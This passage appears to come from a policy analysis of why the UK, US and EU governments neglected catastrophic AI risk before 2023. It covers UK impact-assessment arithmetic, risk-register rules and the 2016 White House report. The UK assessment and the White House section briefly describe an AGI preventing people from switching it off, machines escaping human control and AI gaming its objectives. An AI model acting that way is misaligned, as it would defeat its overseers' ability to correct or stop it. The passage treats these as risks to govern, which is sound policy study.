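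Some messages contained expert information with a fact sheet, some told a story, and the control messages gave only background on the think tank. Each also presented AI either as a matter of economic and international competition or as a matter of ethics. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers recorded whether recipients clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI or attended it.

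Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) found that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with control messages. It concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. Messages about ethics and messages about competition also did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

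These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many people respond to an ordinary email. If 5 in 100 offices would have engaged anyway, a 34% increase brings the number to fewer than 7.

The result counts against a simple version of the evidence explanation, in which officials ignore a subject until experts supply facts. In this experiment a story was enough to get their attention. But clicking takes little effort, and an official might read a story and still demand a formal appraisal before voting for a law. The Williams story was also about a harm that had already happened to a named person. Advocates of action on catastrophic AI risk had no such case, and the experiment did not include a message about catastrophe.

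It did not vary whether legislators were offered a remedy either. An experiment testing Kingdon's claim would have to give some legislators a warning with a draft bill and others the same warning without one.

Another field experiment comes closer to actual decisions. Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, about preparing briefings on 16 real bills and giving each of about 75 legislators four at random. This produced roughly 300 briefings, or 19 per bill, and Zelizer could compare the positions of legislators briefed on a bill with those of legislators who were not. The think tank presents the work as an optimistic account of how lawmakers use expertise.

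However, Zelizer (2018) explains in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that the briefings concerned pending proposals. Somebody had already found a remedy and put it before the legislature. The experiment can show whether information helps legislators decide whether to support an existing bill, but not whether information about a danger would make them ask for one.

CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University, reports that when setting priorities, state legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If ministers behave similarly, the silence of voters and party leaders about AI catastrophe would by itself have been a reason for ministers to neglect it.

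*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) reports that early AI policymaking in the United States also appeared bipartisan. The study examines how such issues later become partisan. Its finding about the early years makes a simple left-right explanation of them less likely, though an ideology that both parties shared, such as confidence in innovation, could still have played a part.

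### When people dislike the remedy

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay suspected that people who dislike the proposed solution to a problem will start to doubt that the problem is real, which they called "solution aversion". A remedy's drawbacks have no logical bearing on whether a danger is real, but Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

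In their best-known experiment, participants received one of two speeches about climate change. One presented technological innovation as the answer, and the other presented restrictive emissions policies. Both described the United States as leading the world. The researchers then asked whether participants accepted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's forecast of how much the world would warm. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, the technology speech also made Republicans far more likely to accept that humans were causing the warming.

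According to the science news site IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the remedy was taxation or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, some experimental and some correlational. One found that people who believed more strongly in free markets were more sceptical about the dangers of air pollution. In the last, which was about crime, the sceptics were supporters of gun control, which suggests that solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives.

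The samples were small. Duke Today reports between 120 and 188 participants for each of three experiments, and only some of them were Republicans. If the climate experiment had 30 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 23 points either way, which would leave the direction of the effect fairly secure but its size uncertain. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of belief, since someone who rejects a forecast right after hearing about a carbon tax may be expressing an opinion about the tax.

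Officials differ from these participants too. They have scientific advisers and colleagues who may challenge a convenient doubt. But they have more at stake in the choice of remedy, because they would have to defend it in public and might have to break a promise to adopt it.

### Why governments may neglect remedies that work

Healy and Malhotra's study of floods, storms and other natural disasters in the United States suggests that governments do poorly even at preventing disasters they know how to prevent. This is evidence that the lack of an instrument isn't the main reason for neglect.

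They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each. Relief spending, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, comes after a disaster. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, comes before it. In simplified form, their model is

vote share = a + b × damage + c × relief + d × preparedness + e × previous vote share

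where vote share is the percentage won by the president's party and a covers fixed differences between counties and years. They measured relief and preparedness as ln(dollars per person + 1), which keeps a few enormous payments from dominating the result.

The estimate for c was 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would therefore add 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the party's share, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.07, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

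The preparedness spending that voters ignored was valuable. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is a saving of more than $7 within four years for each dollar spent, and they put the full value at about $15 per dollar. These are averages over past projects, and officials presumably chose the most urgent ones first, so further spending would achieve less per dollar. It could achieve much less and still be worthwhile.

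The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief between 1985 and 2004, and only $195 million a year on preparedness. Excluding grants to fire departments, most of which were meant to address terrorism, preparedness spending in the three years before each election ranged from $0.53 to $1.59 per person. It was low under Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and both Bushes, so one party's commitments can't explain it. A lack of evidence or policy instruments can't explain it either, because engineers can build flood defences and measure their effects.

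Healy and Malhotra tested explanations for why voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so forgetfulness alone doesn't explain the difference. Voters ignored even large preparedness projects and those that a president had started and finished within one term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Preparedness spending mostly pays for things people share, and only 0.4% of it went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went directly to them.

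This study was observational, and politicians don't distribute relief money at random. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, which could make its effect on votes look larger than it was. The researchers controlled for each county's previous vote and fixed characteristics, but other differences may remain.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), a later survey experiment, reports that the public is as interested in preparedness as in relief, which also casts doubt on the idea that voters don't care. According to the 2035 Initiative's brief on the same research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that voters care more about relief. People may favour preparedness when a survey describes it to them and still not notice it when they vote.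 Either way, a politician who expects no reward for preparedness has little reason to spend money on it.

The incentive to prevent an AI catastrophe would be weaker still. Nobody can see a catastrophe that a policy averted, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, no voters would be left to punish the government for failing. Governments do sometimes invest heavily in prevention, as they did in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But airport security is highly visible, as Healy and Malhotra point out, while a register of large AI models is not.

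Electoral incentives therefore offer a reason for inaction separate from ideology, evidence and missing instruments. But they don't explain the change in 2023 very well on their own, because winning votes through prevention remained difficult that year.

### Was the remedy missing or unwelcome?

Solution aversion makes government inaction before 2023 harder to interpret, because officials may doubt a problem when its available remedies conflict with their ideology. Suppose a minister who favours light regulation heard about catastrophic AI risk in 2018. Many of the remedies then being discussed were the drastic ones that Perry and Uuk reviewed, such as a moratorium on research. If Campbell and Kay are right, hearing about those remedies would have made the minister less inclined to believe in the danger. The minister would then have sincerely asked for more evidence, and an observer would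 have attributed the inaction to a high evidence threshold.

A missing policy instrument could have the same effect as an unwelcome one. When nobody offers a modest measure, people who hear a warning may assume that a drastic measure will follow, and therefore doubt the warning. This is an inference from Campbell and Kay's work, which compared remedies people liked with remedies they disliked. If it is right, the shortage of moderate proposals helped produce the ideological disbelief, and a minister who doubted the risk might have taken it seriously if the first proposal had been a research programme or a reporting duty.

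The explanations still predict different reactions to new evidence and new instruments:

| What changes | Evidence threshold too high | No instrument available | Solution aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence, same remedies | Officials believe in the risk more and act | Officials believe in the risk more but don't act | Officials who dislike the remedies keep doubting the risk |
| A new instrument that officials like | Little change | Officials act, with the same view of the risk | Officials believe in the risk more and act |
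| A new instrument that officials dislike | Little change | Officials take up the subject and argue about the instrument | Officials doubt the risk more |

If officials suddenly took an interest in AI risk after a usable policy instrument appeared, that would therefore not prove that the lack of one had been the only obstacle. They might have started to believe in the danger because they now found the remedy acceptable. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to know what officials believed as well as what they did.

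An experiment could measure how the strength of evidence and the availability of a remedy affect officials' responses to catastrophic AI risk. Researchers would give all officials the same description of the risk, but randomly vary the strength of the evidence and the remedy offered, with one group told of no remedy. They would then ask officials how likely they thought the danger was and whether they would support action. Schiff and Schiff came closest in their choice of participants and subject, but they studied attention to AI in general. Campbell and Kay varied the remedy, but they studied climate change and crime.

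None of this research shows how a minister in London, Ottawa or Washington weighed catastrophic AI risk before 2023. State legislators don't run ministries, survey participants don't have to defend a policy in public, and voters in flood-prone counties were judging dangers they had seen before. Ministers also decide collectively, on advice shaped by departmental rules and several layers of officials. Interviews with UK civil servants get closer to the people who gave that advice, but interviewees can be mistaken about their own motives.

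## Appraisal rules and risk registers: where catastrophic AI risk dropped out

Two routine procedures could have put catastrophic AI risk in front of British ministers. When a department proposes a measure, officials write an impact assessment that compares its costs with its benefits. The government also keeps a register of national risks that lists the emergencies departments should prepare for. In a March 2023 impact assessment, officials described existential risk from AI but left it out of the calculations. The register's rules made it hard to include such a risk at all.

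### The impact assessment of March 2023

Officials finished the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) on 23 March 2023, six days before ministers published the white paper on AI regulation that it supports. Paragraphs 25 to 31 discuss harms to people who neither make nor use an AI system. Economists call such harms externalities, and they are a standard reason for a government to step in, because companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that fall on others.

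One of these externalities is existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence. The officials say AGI could cause disaster if somebody programmed it to do something devastating, or if it pursued a useful goal by destructive means, such as preventing people from switching it off. They note that many experts expect AGI at some point but disagree widely about when. They conclude that it is "prudent and sensible" to build up the capacity to regulate these future risks.

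The next part of the assessment lists the harms that regulation should tackle, including hidden recommendation systems, deepfakes, price-fixing by algorithms and addictive social media, but it leaves out AGI. One proposed measure of success is a fall in the share of British people who have experienced harm from AI, which would count a catastrophe only after it had happened.

The officials then compared three options with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow principles voluntarily. Option 2 would give those regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, and add a central team of about 50 people to coordinate the regulators and look out for new risks. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator to enforce binding requirements, which the officials took from the draft EU AI Act of April 2021. None of these options targeted the most capable models, for example by requiring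 developers to report large training runs.

#### The only benefit with a price

The officials put a price on one benefit, which was extra demand for AI from customers who trust it more. They asked experts how far each option would raise trust on a five-point scale, and the answer for options 1 and 2 was 0.05 points. They multiplied this by 40%, because AI regulation affects only two of the five kinds of risk that shoppers worry about. They then multiplied by 0.12, the effect of perceived risk on people's intention to buy. That figure comes from a study of online shopping, and the officials themselves call it a weak assumption. With £11,232 million of AI revenue and a profit margin of 10%, the sum for 2023 was

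0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232m × 10% = £2.7m

A similar calculation for data sharing added £0.1 million. Options 1 and 2 each had a benefit of £35.9 million over ten years, discounted at 3.5% a year. When the officials varied their assumptions about trust, this figure ranged from £4.2 million to £121.6 million. If regulation made AI safer, the only resulting benefit they counted was that people would buy more AI.

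The costs were much larger, especially for option 3, which included £6.7 billion in compliance costs for businesses. The officials rated the reduction in harm to consumers in words but did not put a monetary value on it.

| Option | Costs over ten years | Benefits over ten years | Net value | Reduction in AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary principles | £203.4m | £35.9m | −£167.6m | Low |
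| 2. Legal duty on regulators, central team | £387.0m | £35.9m | −£351.1m | Medium |
| 3. New AI regulator, binding requirements | £7,566.7m | £56.7m | −£7,510.1m | High |

Doing nothing has a net value of zero, so on these figures it beats all three options. The officials still recommended option 2, which cost nearly twice as much as option 1 and had the same priced benefit. They justified the choice by comparing the options' advantages and drawbacks against the aims of economic growth, public trust and Britain's position as a global leader in AI.

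This bears on the explanation based on evidence, because option 2 would also have failed if British appraisal rules had excluded every benefit that officials couldn't price. Officials could base a decision on unpriced benefits when those benefits served one of the government's aims. Preventing a catastrophe was not a separate aim, although "addressing key AI risks" appears as a way of increasing public trust.

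### What a catastrophe would have added to the sum

Anyone with the published figures could have run the ordinary break-even test on option 3. At the time the Department for Transport valued preventing one road death at about £2 million, and the UK had about 67 million people. Their lives were therefore worth £134 trillion by the government's own yardstick, and the calculation is

£7,510.1m ÷ (67 million × £2m) = 0.0056%, or about 1 in 18,000

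Option 3 would have covered its net cost if it lowered everyone's risk of death by that much. If the catastrophe were ten years away and officials discounted the lives at 3.5% a year, the required reduction would be 1 in 13,000. Without discounting, options 1 and 2 would have needed reductions of about 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 380,000.

The cost of option 3 was uncertain. The officials assumed 8% of AI systems would count as high-risk, but in one survey 33% of companies thought theirs might. At 33%, the net cost would rise to £21.9 billion and the break-even point to about 1 in 6,000. If fewer businesses had to act than the officials expected, the net cost would fall to £4.4 billion and the break-even point to about 1 in 31,000.

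These numbers are small compared with most published estimates of the risk. Option 3 would have had to remove only about a seventieth of the 0.38% risk estimated by the median forecasting specialist. The comparison is biased towards option 3, because the forecast runs to 2100 and the costs cover only ten years. A fair test would either include compliance costs for several more decades or count only the risk in the first decade.

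#### Would option 3 have lowered the risk?

A much stronger objection is that nobody knew whether option 3 would lower this risk at all. The draft EU AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for high-risk ones, such as traffic management and exam scoring. Requirements such as risk management, activity logs and human oversight might have improved habits across the industry, but the draft had no category for a very capable general-purpose system. The British officials noticed a version of this problem. They wrote that ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act, so the Act was "not set-up to deal with these types of issues".

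The measure could even have raised the risk. The assessment cites industry's view that investment would flow to countries with light rules. If so, strict British rules might have moved AI development to places with less oversight, though no one knows whether that would have made a catastrophe more likely. A break-even point of 1 in 18,000 isn't a reason to adopt a measure when it is this uncertain whether the measure would raise or lower the risk.

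The sum still shows that the −£7.5 billion in the table could not settle the matter, because that figure is the net value of option 3 only if the option's effect on existential risk is zero or too small to count. The officials could have defended that assumption in a sentence by writing that rules for exam scoring would do little to reduce the risk from AGI. That would also have raised the question of what kind of rule would reduce it.

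The Treasury's Green Book, the appraisal guidance the officials followed, recommends "switching values", which show how far an uncertain number would have to change before a different option became preferable. The officials tested how their results changed with the number of businesses affected, the number of AI systems per firm, the share of high-risk systems and the growth in trust. They didn't run the same kind of test for the one harm they had described as existential, although the Green Book would have allowed it.

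#### Guesses that the officials did make

A shortage of evidence can't fully explain the omission, because the officials were willing to guess elsewhere. For growth, they took two forecasts of what British businesses would spend on AI in 2025, which were £20 billion apart, and supposed that better regulation might close 10% to 20% of the gap. That gave £2 billion to £4 billion a year in extra spending on AI, which isn't the same as a benefit. For discrimination, they took an estimate that unfair treatment at work costs the economy £127 billion. They assumed that AI caused 1% of this and that regulation would prevent 10% of AI's share, which gave a gain of about £127 million, rounded to £100 million. They couldn't say what period this covered, because the study behind the £127 billion was no longer online.

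They kept both guesses out of the net values and used them only to illustrate the possible scale. No such illustration exists for catastrophe, although the discrimination method would have been easy to copy. If there was a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in Britain, and regulation could cut that risk by 10%, the gain would be £134 billion, or 18 times the net cost of option 3. An official might reasonably have thought that figure absurd, since both percentages are invented. The discrimination example also relies on invented percentages, but that harm was real and somebody had tried to measure it.

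The cost estimates also include guesses, and these did enter the net values. The officials marked four of their assumptions "No evidence to support this estimate", including the share of businesses that would change their behaviour and the cost to each of them under options 1 and 2. They explained that the document was a first version for consultation, and that they had included weak numbers to show their method and attract better ones. The same reasoning would have justified including a weak number for existential risk.

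It is hard to tell from the document why nobody did. The officials may have thought the number would embarrass ministers, that none of the options had any bearing on AGI, or that extinction didn't belong in a table of business costs. The assessment is also late evidence about the years before 2023, because officials wrote it after ChatGPT had made AGI a more respectable subject. Their predecessors may have given the risk even less attention.

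### How the national risk register worked

The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's confidential ranking of around 130 dangers, from terrorism to flooding, and the National Risk Register is its public version. Each danger gets a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and scores for likelihood and impact. The government could have assessed catastrophic AI risk this way before anyone had thought of a remedy, whereas an impact assessment requires a proposed measure.

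In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explained to a House of Lords committee how the rules treated unusual risks. He drew on twelve interviews with current and former civil servants, most of which he and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, had carried out before Covid-19.

Three of the rules are especially important for AI:

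- **Time horizon.** Until 2019 the assessment looked five years ahead, with some attention to the longer term. In 2019 officials cut this to two years.
- **Likelihood.** Risks less likely than about 1 in 100,000 a year did not go into the document, although officials considered them while preparing it.
- **Impact.** Scores ran from 1 to 5, and each level covered about five times as many deaths as the one below. The top level began at 1,000 deaths and had no upper limit.

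The likelihood rule alone might not have excluded AI. If the forecasting specialists' 0.38% by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2022, it would come to about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the cut-off. But hardly anyone thought the danger was spread evenly, and most people who worried about it expected much more capable systems to arrive first, perhaps in decades. A two-year test would exclude a risk that was negligible over those two years, however serious it later became.

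The cut-off is also a strange rule for a danger that could kill everyone. A 1 in 100,000 annual chance of losing the whole British population amounts to 670 expected deaths a year, a loss of about £1.3 billion if each life is valued at £2 million. Hilton pointed out that some unlikely disasters could kill millions but be cheap to prepare for. The rule also requires officials to know roughly how likely a risk is. When nobody knows, they have to include the risk or exclude it based on a guess.

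Once a risk was in the register, the cap would have limited its impact score to 5. The death of everyone in Britain scored 5, the same as an accident that killed 1,001 people, but would have scored 11 if the scale had continued in the same pattern.

#### What officials said about the rules

Civil servants told Hilton that political short-termism gave them little incentive to investigate long-term risks. Some said decision-makers would not engage unless officials could describe a concrete and imminent danger. These interviews are the nearest thing to direct testimony that the evidence threshold affected what reached ministers. They are limited evidence because Hilton spoke to only a dozen people, the interviews were about risk planning in general and not AI, and Hilton had campaigned for the Lords to set up the committee.

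Roger Hargreaves defended the rules in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), six weeks after taking charge of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the process. Hargreaves said the assessment was meant to help people plan for emergencies, and that a shorter period allowed a more precise account of each risk. Two years, Hargreaves argued, was long enough to prepare much better for most emergencies, while long-term problems such as climate change belonged to policy departments, which had their own ways of assessing them.

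This division of labour is sensible if some department is responsible for the long-term problem. The government publishes a separate climate change risk assessment, and it had a five-year plan for antibiotic-resistant infections. Catastrophic AI risk had no comparable assessment or plan, so it could be left out of both systems without anybody deciding to ignore it.

Hargreaves also gave one of the clearest official statements that a risk can be left off a list because there is no remedy for it. Asked about very unlikely disasters, Hargreaves said officials had debated including a large meteor strike. It would clearly be serious, but it was out of scope because of "the extent to which we can assess and meaningfully plan for it". The answer combines two of the rival explanations, because officials doubted both that they could assess the risk and that they could do anything about it.

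Lord O'Shaughnessy then asked how the process dealt with risks with no recent precedent, and gave AI as an example. Hargreaves replied, without mentioning AI, that the scenarios were all plausible but had not all happened before, and that officials also looked at trends and talked to academics. Hargreaves had earlier suggested that some extreme risks "sit more sensibly under academic consideration", and had described the process as evidence-led and not "a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie".

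### What the register did to pandemic planning

Covid-19 tested these rules. The 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases", which included new coronaviruses. Officials rated both four out of five for likelihood over the next five years. They expected an influenza pandemic to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people and an emerging disease to kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, Covid-19 had been recorded as the cause of 166,730 deaths, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). When the Lords debated the subject in January 2023, the opening speaker put the toll at about 211,000 (Hansard, 2023).

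The low estimate affected the government's preparations. The Department of Health built its plans around influenza, and Hilton found that this shaped stockpiles and vaccine development. The influenza strategy included isolating sick people and possibly closing schools, but it did not discuss lockdowns. Hargreaves told the committee that influenza was the pandemic on which "there was absolute consensus". Officials had expected diseases like SARS to die out quickly, as earlier outbreaks had.

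The estimate of 100 deaths was too low because it was based on recent outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola, although academic papers available in 2017 already warned that a disease other than influenza could kill millions. Hilton blamed the gaps in the rules for this mistake, but three of these gaps don't explain it. The estimate dates from 2017, and officials shortened the horizon only in 2019. The likelihood cut-off didn't exclude emerging diseases, which scored four out of five. The cap on impact made no difference because 100 deaths is well below the top of the scale.

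Officials also waited for recent examples before adding other risks to the register. They added volcanic ash in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland had closed much of Europe's airspace, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was quite likely. They added disinformation in 2020, after false stories had led people to attack 5G phone masts. If officials waited for a recent example even when historical records pointed to a danger, they were unlikely to add one that had never occurred.

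The pandemic also shows that putting a risk on the register does not guarantee adequate preparation. Influenza had been in the highest category since 2010. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. Officials had a list of remedies but still did too little. A participant told the Lords that Brexit and other priorities had left little will to act on the lessons.

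British officials could plan for distant and uncertain dangers. Hilton praised Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for protecting London from flooding that officials can adapt as they learn how fast the sea is rising. Its planners had tide records and an existing barrier to work with, while anyone planning for AGI would have had nothing comparable.

### What changed after the Lords' report

After hearing from 85 witnesses and receiving 99 written submissions, the House of Lords committee concluded in December 2021 that the risk assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and that its two-year horizon led officials to underrate such risks. The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, had told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee asked for a five-year assessment of every risk, and a 15-year assessment of the most serious,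 unlikely or slow-moving ones. It also recommended that officials rate how vulnerable the country is to each risk, which would help when nobody can estimate the likelihood.

Ministers accepted much of this. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) rejected two recommendations outright and described a review of the method with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The government returned to a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards and kept two years for deliberate attacks. When Lord Clement-Jones asked in January 2023 whether officials would look beyond five years, the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years", according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

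Officials shortened the horizon in 2019 and lengthened it again after the pandemic began. The Conservatives were in power both times, which suggests that the rule was an administrative choice and not party doctrine.

AI entered the public register in August 2023 as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, society or national security. The examples in that edition were harmful disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. Unlike acute risks, chronic risks in the register get no worst-case scenario and no scores for likelihood or impact. The government kept AI classified as chronic in January 2025 and published a separate analysis of chronic risks that July. A sudden catastrophe caused by AI still has no score in these documents that officials could compare with a pandemic or a power failure.

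Other reforms have aimed to prepare for emergencies of every kind. The UK Government announced a review of national resilience in July 2024 and set up a single Cabinet committee on it. In its 2025 action plan, it described a new academy that can train up to 4,000 people a year. These measures would help with the aftermath of many disasters but would do little to stop people losing control of an AI system.

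### American and European rules

From 2003, the White House budget office's Circular A-4 told American agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations in money where they could. Where an important benefit had no price, they were to run a break-even analysis. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, they also had to analyse the uncertainty formally. If the science was too uncertain for probabilities, they could present several scenarios without estimating how likely each was.

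An American official could therefore have argued for a rule against catastrophic AI risk under the circular. The Department of Homeland Security did much the same for terrorism by calculating how many attacks a security rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. The circular's discount rates were 3% and 7%, but it allowed lower ones for effects on future generations. The rates are partly a political choice. The Biden administration cut the main rate to 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration ordered a return to the 2003 version of the circular in 2025.

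But the circular applies only once an agency proposes a regulation. No American agency had proposed one against catastrophic AI risk before 2023, so none had been rejected for failing the cost-benefit test.

Memorandum M-21-06, the White House's November 2020 guidance to agencies on regulating private companies' use of AI, was a more direct obstacle. It covered only "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks. It explicitly excluded systems that could match or surpass people across many fields or improve their own abilities, and described these as more theoretical. An agency that followed the memorandum closely would have had no reason to consider the systems that most accounts of catastrophic AI risk are about.

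For the AI it covered, the memorandum asked agencies to weigh expected costs against expected benefits and to consider not regulating. It warned them against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. These instructions reflect the Trump administration's wish to remove barriers to AI. The reason for excluding general AI is less clear. It may have been the same wish, or the view that such systems were too far off to be worth an agency's time.

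The European Commission published its impact assessment in April 2021, together with the draft AI Act. The Commission's rules asked officials to quantify costs and benefits where possible and describe the rest, but didn't require a proposal's monetary benefits to exceed its costs. Commission officials compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. They estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. The British officials, who called this the most comprehensive public analysis of AI regulation to date, cite an overall cost estimate of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. The main benefits were safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and the Commission went ahead without putting a monetary value on them.

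Catastrophic risk could have passed such a flexible test, but it was absent because the Commission had defined the problem as harm from particular uses of AI. The draft Act let the Commission add new high-risk uses later, but only in areas already on the list, such as policing and education. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission had to consider whether reports or documented allegations showed that it had already caused harm or given rise to serious concern. These rules offered no obvious way to cover a danger from a general-purpose system that had not yet harmed anyone.

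| Rules | What officials had to do | Could catastrophic AI risk have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| UK impact assessment | Price what they could and describe the rest | Yes, but officials named the risk and then left it out of the sums |
| UK risk assessment from 2019 | Score risks likely enough to matter within two years | Hardly, unless officials thought the danger was close |
| US Circular A-4 | Compare costs and benefits, with break-even analysis for unpriced benefits | Yes, but no agency proposed a rule to test |
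| US memorandum M-21-06 | Weigh costs and benefits of regulating narrow AI | No, because general AI was out of scope |
| EU impact assessment | Compare options, with or without prices for benefits | Yes, but officials defined the problem as harm from particular uses |

Britain and the EU appraised nearly the same measure with much the same evidence, but the European Commission proposed it as law and British officials rejected it as a heavy burden on business. This was partly because, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology points out, the Commission had to keep 27 countries from each writing their own rules, which gave it more reason to legislate. The two governments also wanted different things from AI policy, and their priorities evidently shaped what they did about discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products. But although the EU was keen to regulate AI and Britain was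 reluctant, they did not differ in this way on catastrophic risk, since both appraised a measure that had not been designed to address it.

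## Reasons given in official reports and strategies, 2016 to March 2023

On 12 October 2016, the White House and a committee of British MPs each published a report on artificial intelligence. Both had heard warnings that machines might one day escape human control, and both decided it was too early to do much about this risk. Over the next six and a half years, official bodies and their advisers gave four main reasons for not doing more: there was too little evidence, the danger was too far off, it needed no separate action, and regulation would slow growth or help rivals.

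### The White House argument

The National Science and Technology Council wrote its report after five public workshops and 161 written submissions. It understood the danger people were warning about, which was that machines might improve themselves until nobody could understand or control them, leaving humanity powerless or extinct. It then reasoned in three steps:

1. General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, is at least decades away.
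2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The fears should therefore have little effect on current policy.

The council added that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but that it should not be the main driver of AI policy.

#### Was general AI decades away?

The council based the first step mainly on a consensus among private-sector experts. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 24 years away. In a footnote, it said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

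The council had good reasons to distrust people who expected general AI soon. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters expected general AI within 20 years. Another review found that technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip.

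But if long-range forecasts are that poor, they can't support a confident claim that general AI is decades away either. On the council's own evidence, nobody knew when it would arrive. The survey didn't rule out an early arrival, since someone who gives even odds of general AI by 2040 must give some chance to the years before.

#### Were the right policies the same either way?

The second step matters most, because it would make the timing irrelevant. Suppose a measure costs C, brings a benefit B if the fears are justified and a benefit b if they are not. With q as the probability that they are justified, the measure is worth taking if

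q × B + (1 − q) × b > C

The council claims that almost every measure worth its cost if the fears are justified (B > C) is also worth its cost if they are not (b > C). A cheap measure that helps only if the fears are justified is an exception. If it costs $10 million and saves $1 billion in that case but nothing otherwise, it is worth taking whenever q, the probability that the fears are justified, is above 1%.

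The council itself recommended something close to this. It asked officials to watch for signs that general AI was approaching and report them to senior leaders, and asked companies to tell the government when they expected to reach such milestones. Early warning of general AI is useful mainly if general AI might arrive and cause trouble. The council also wanted research into how people might manage the challenges of more capable systems. The wording "almost exactly" allows for exceptions like these, but they show that the fears did justify some separate action.

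Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, proposed a larger exception. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to detect and analyse powerful AI around the world as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such detection would have been useful mainly if powerful AI proved dangerous, and it would have been expensive. Hibbard did not explain how inspectors would recognise a powerful system.

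Present and future safety problems overlapped. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, told the White House that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. X, Google's research laboratory for ambitious projects, said that work on problems such as machines gaming their objectives would also improve products. If they were right, a government could do much of the necessary research without believing in superintelligence.

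Even so, two people can favour the same policy and disagree about how much of it is needed. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. An official who thought AI might kill everyone would want a far larger share of that money to go to safety than one worried about faulty driverless cars. The second step fails most clearly here, because the council treated agreement on the kind of policy as agreement on the amount.

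#### Drones got stricter treatment

The council's report also describes the government's very different approach to drones. A rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread commercial flights by small drones for the first time, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within the operator's sight and not over people. Officials planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely. The Federal Aviation Administration had also opened a registration service for drones.

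The Obama administration restricted drones before asking for evidence that they were safe, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration already had legal powers over airspace and staff who knew how to use them, but no agency had powers over general AI. The different treatment of drones and AI is therefore more consistent with the lack of a usable policy instrument than with ideology, although a drone hitting an aircraft is also a much more familiar danger.

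### Obama and the outside submissions

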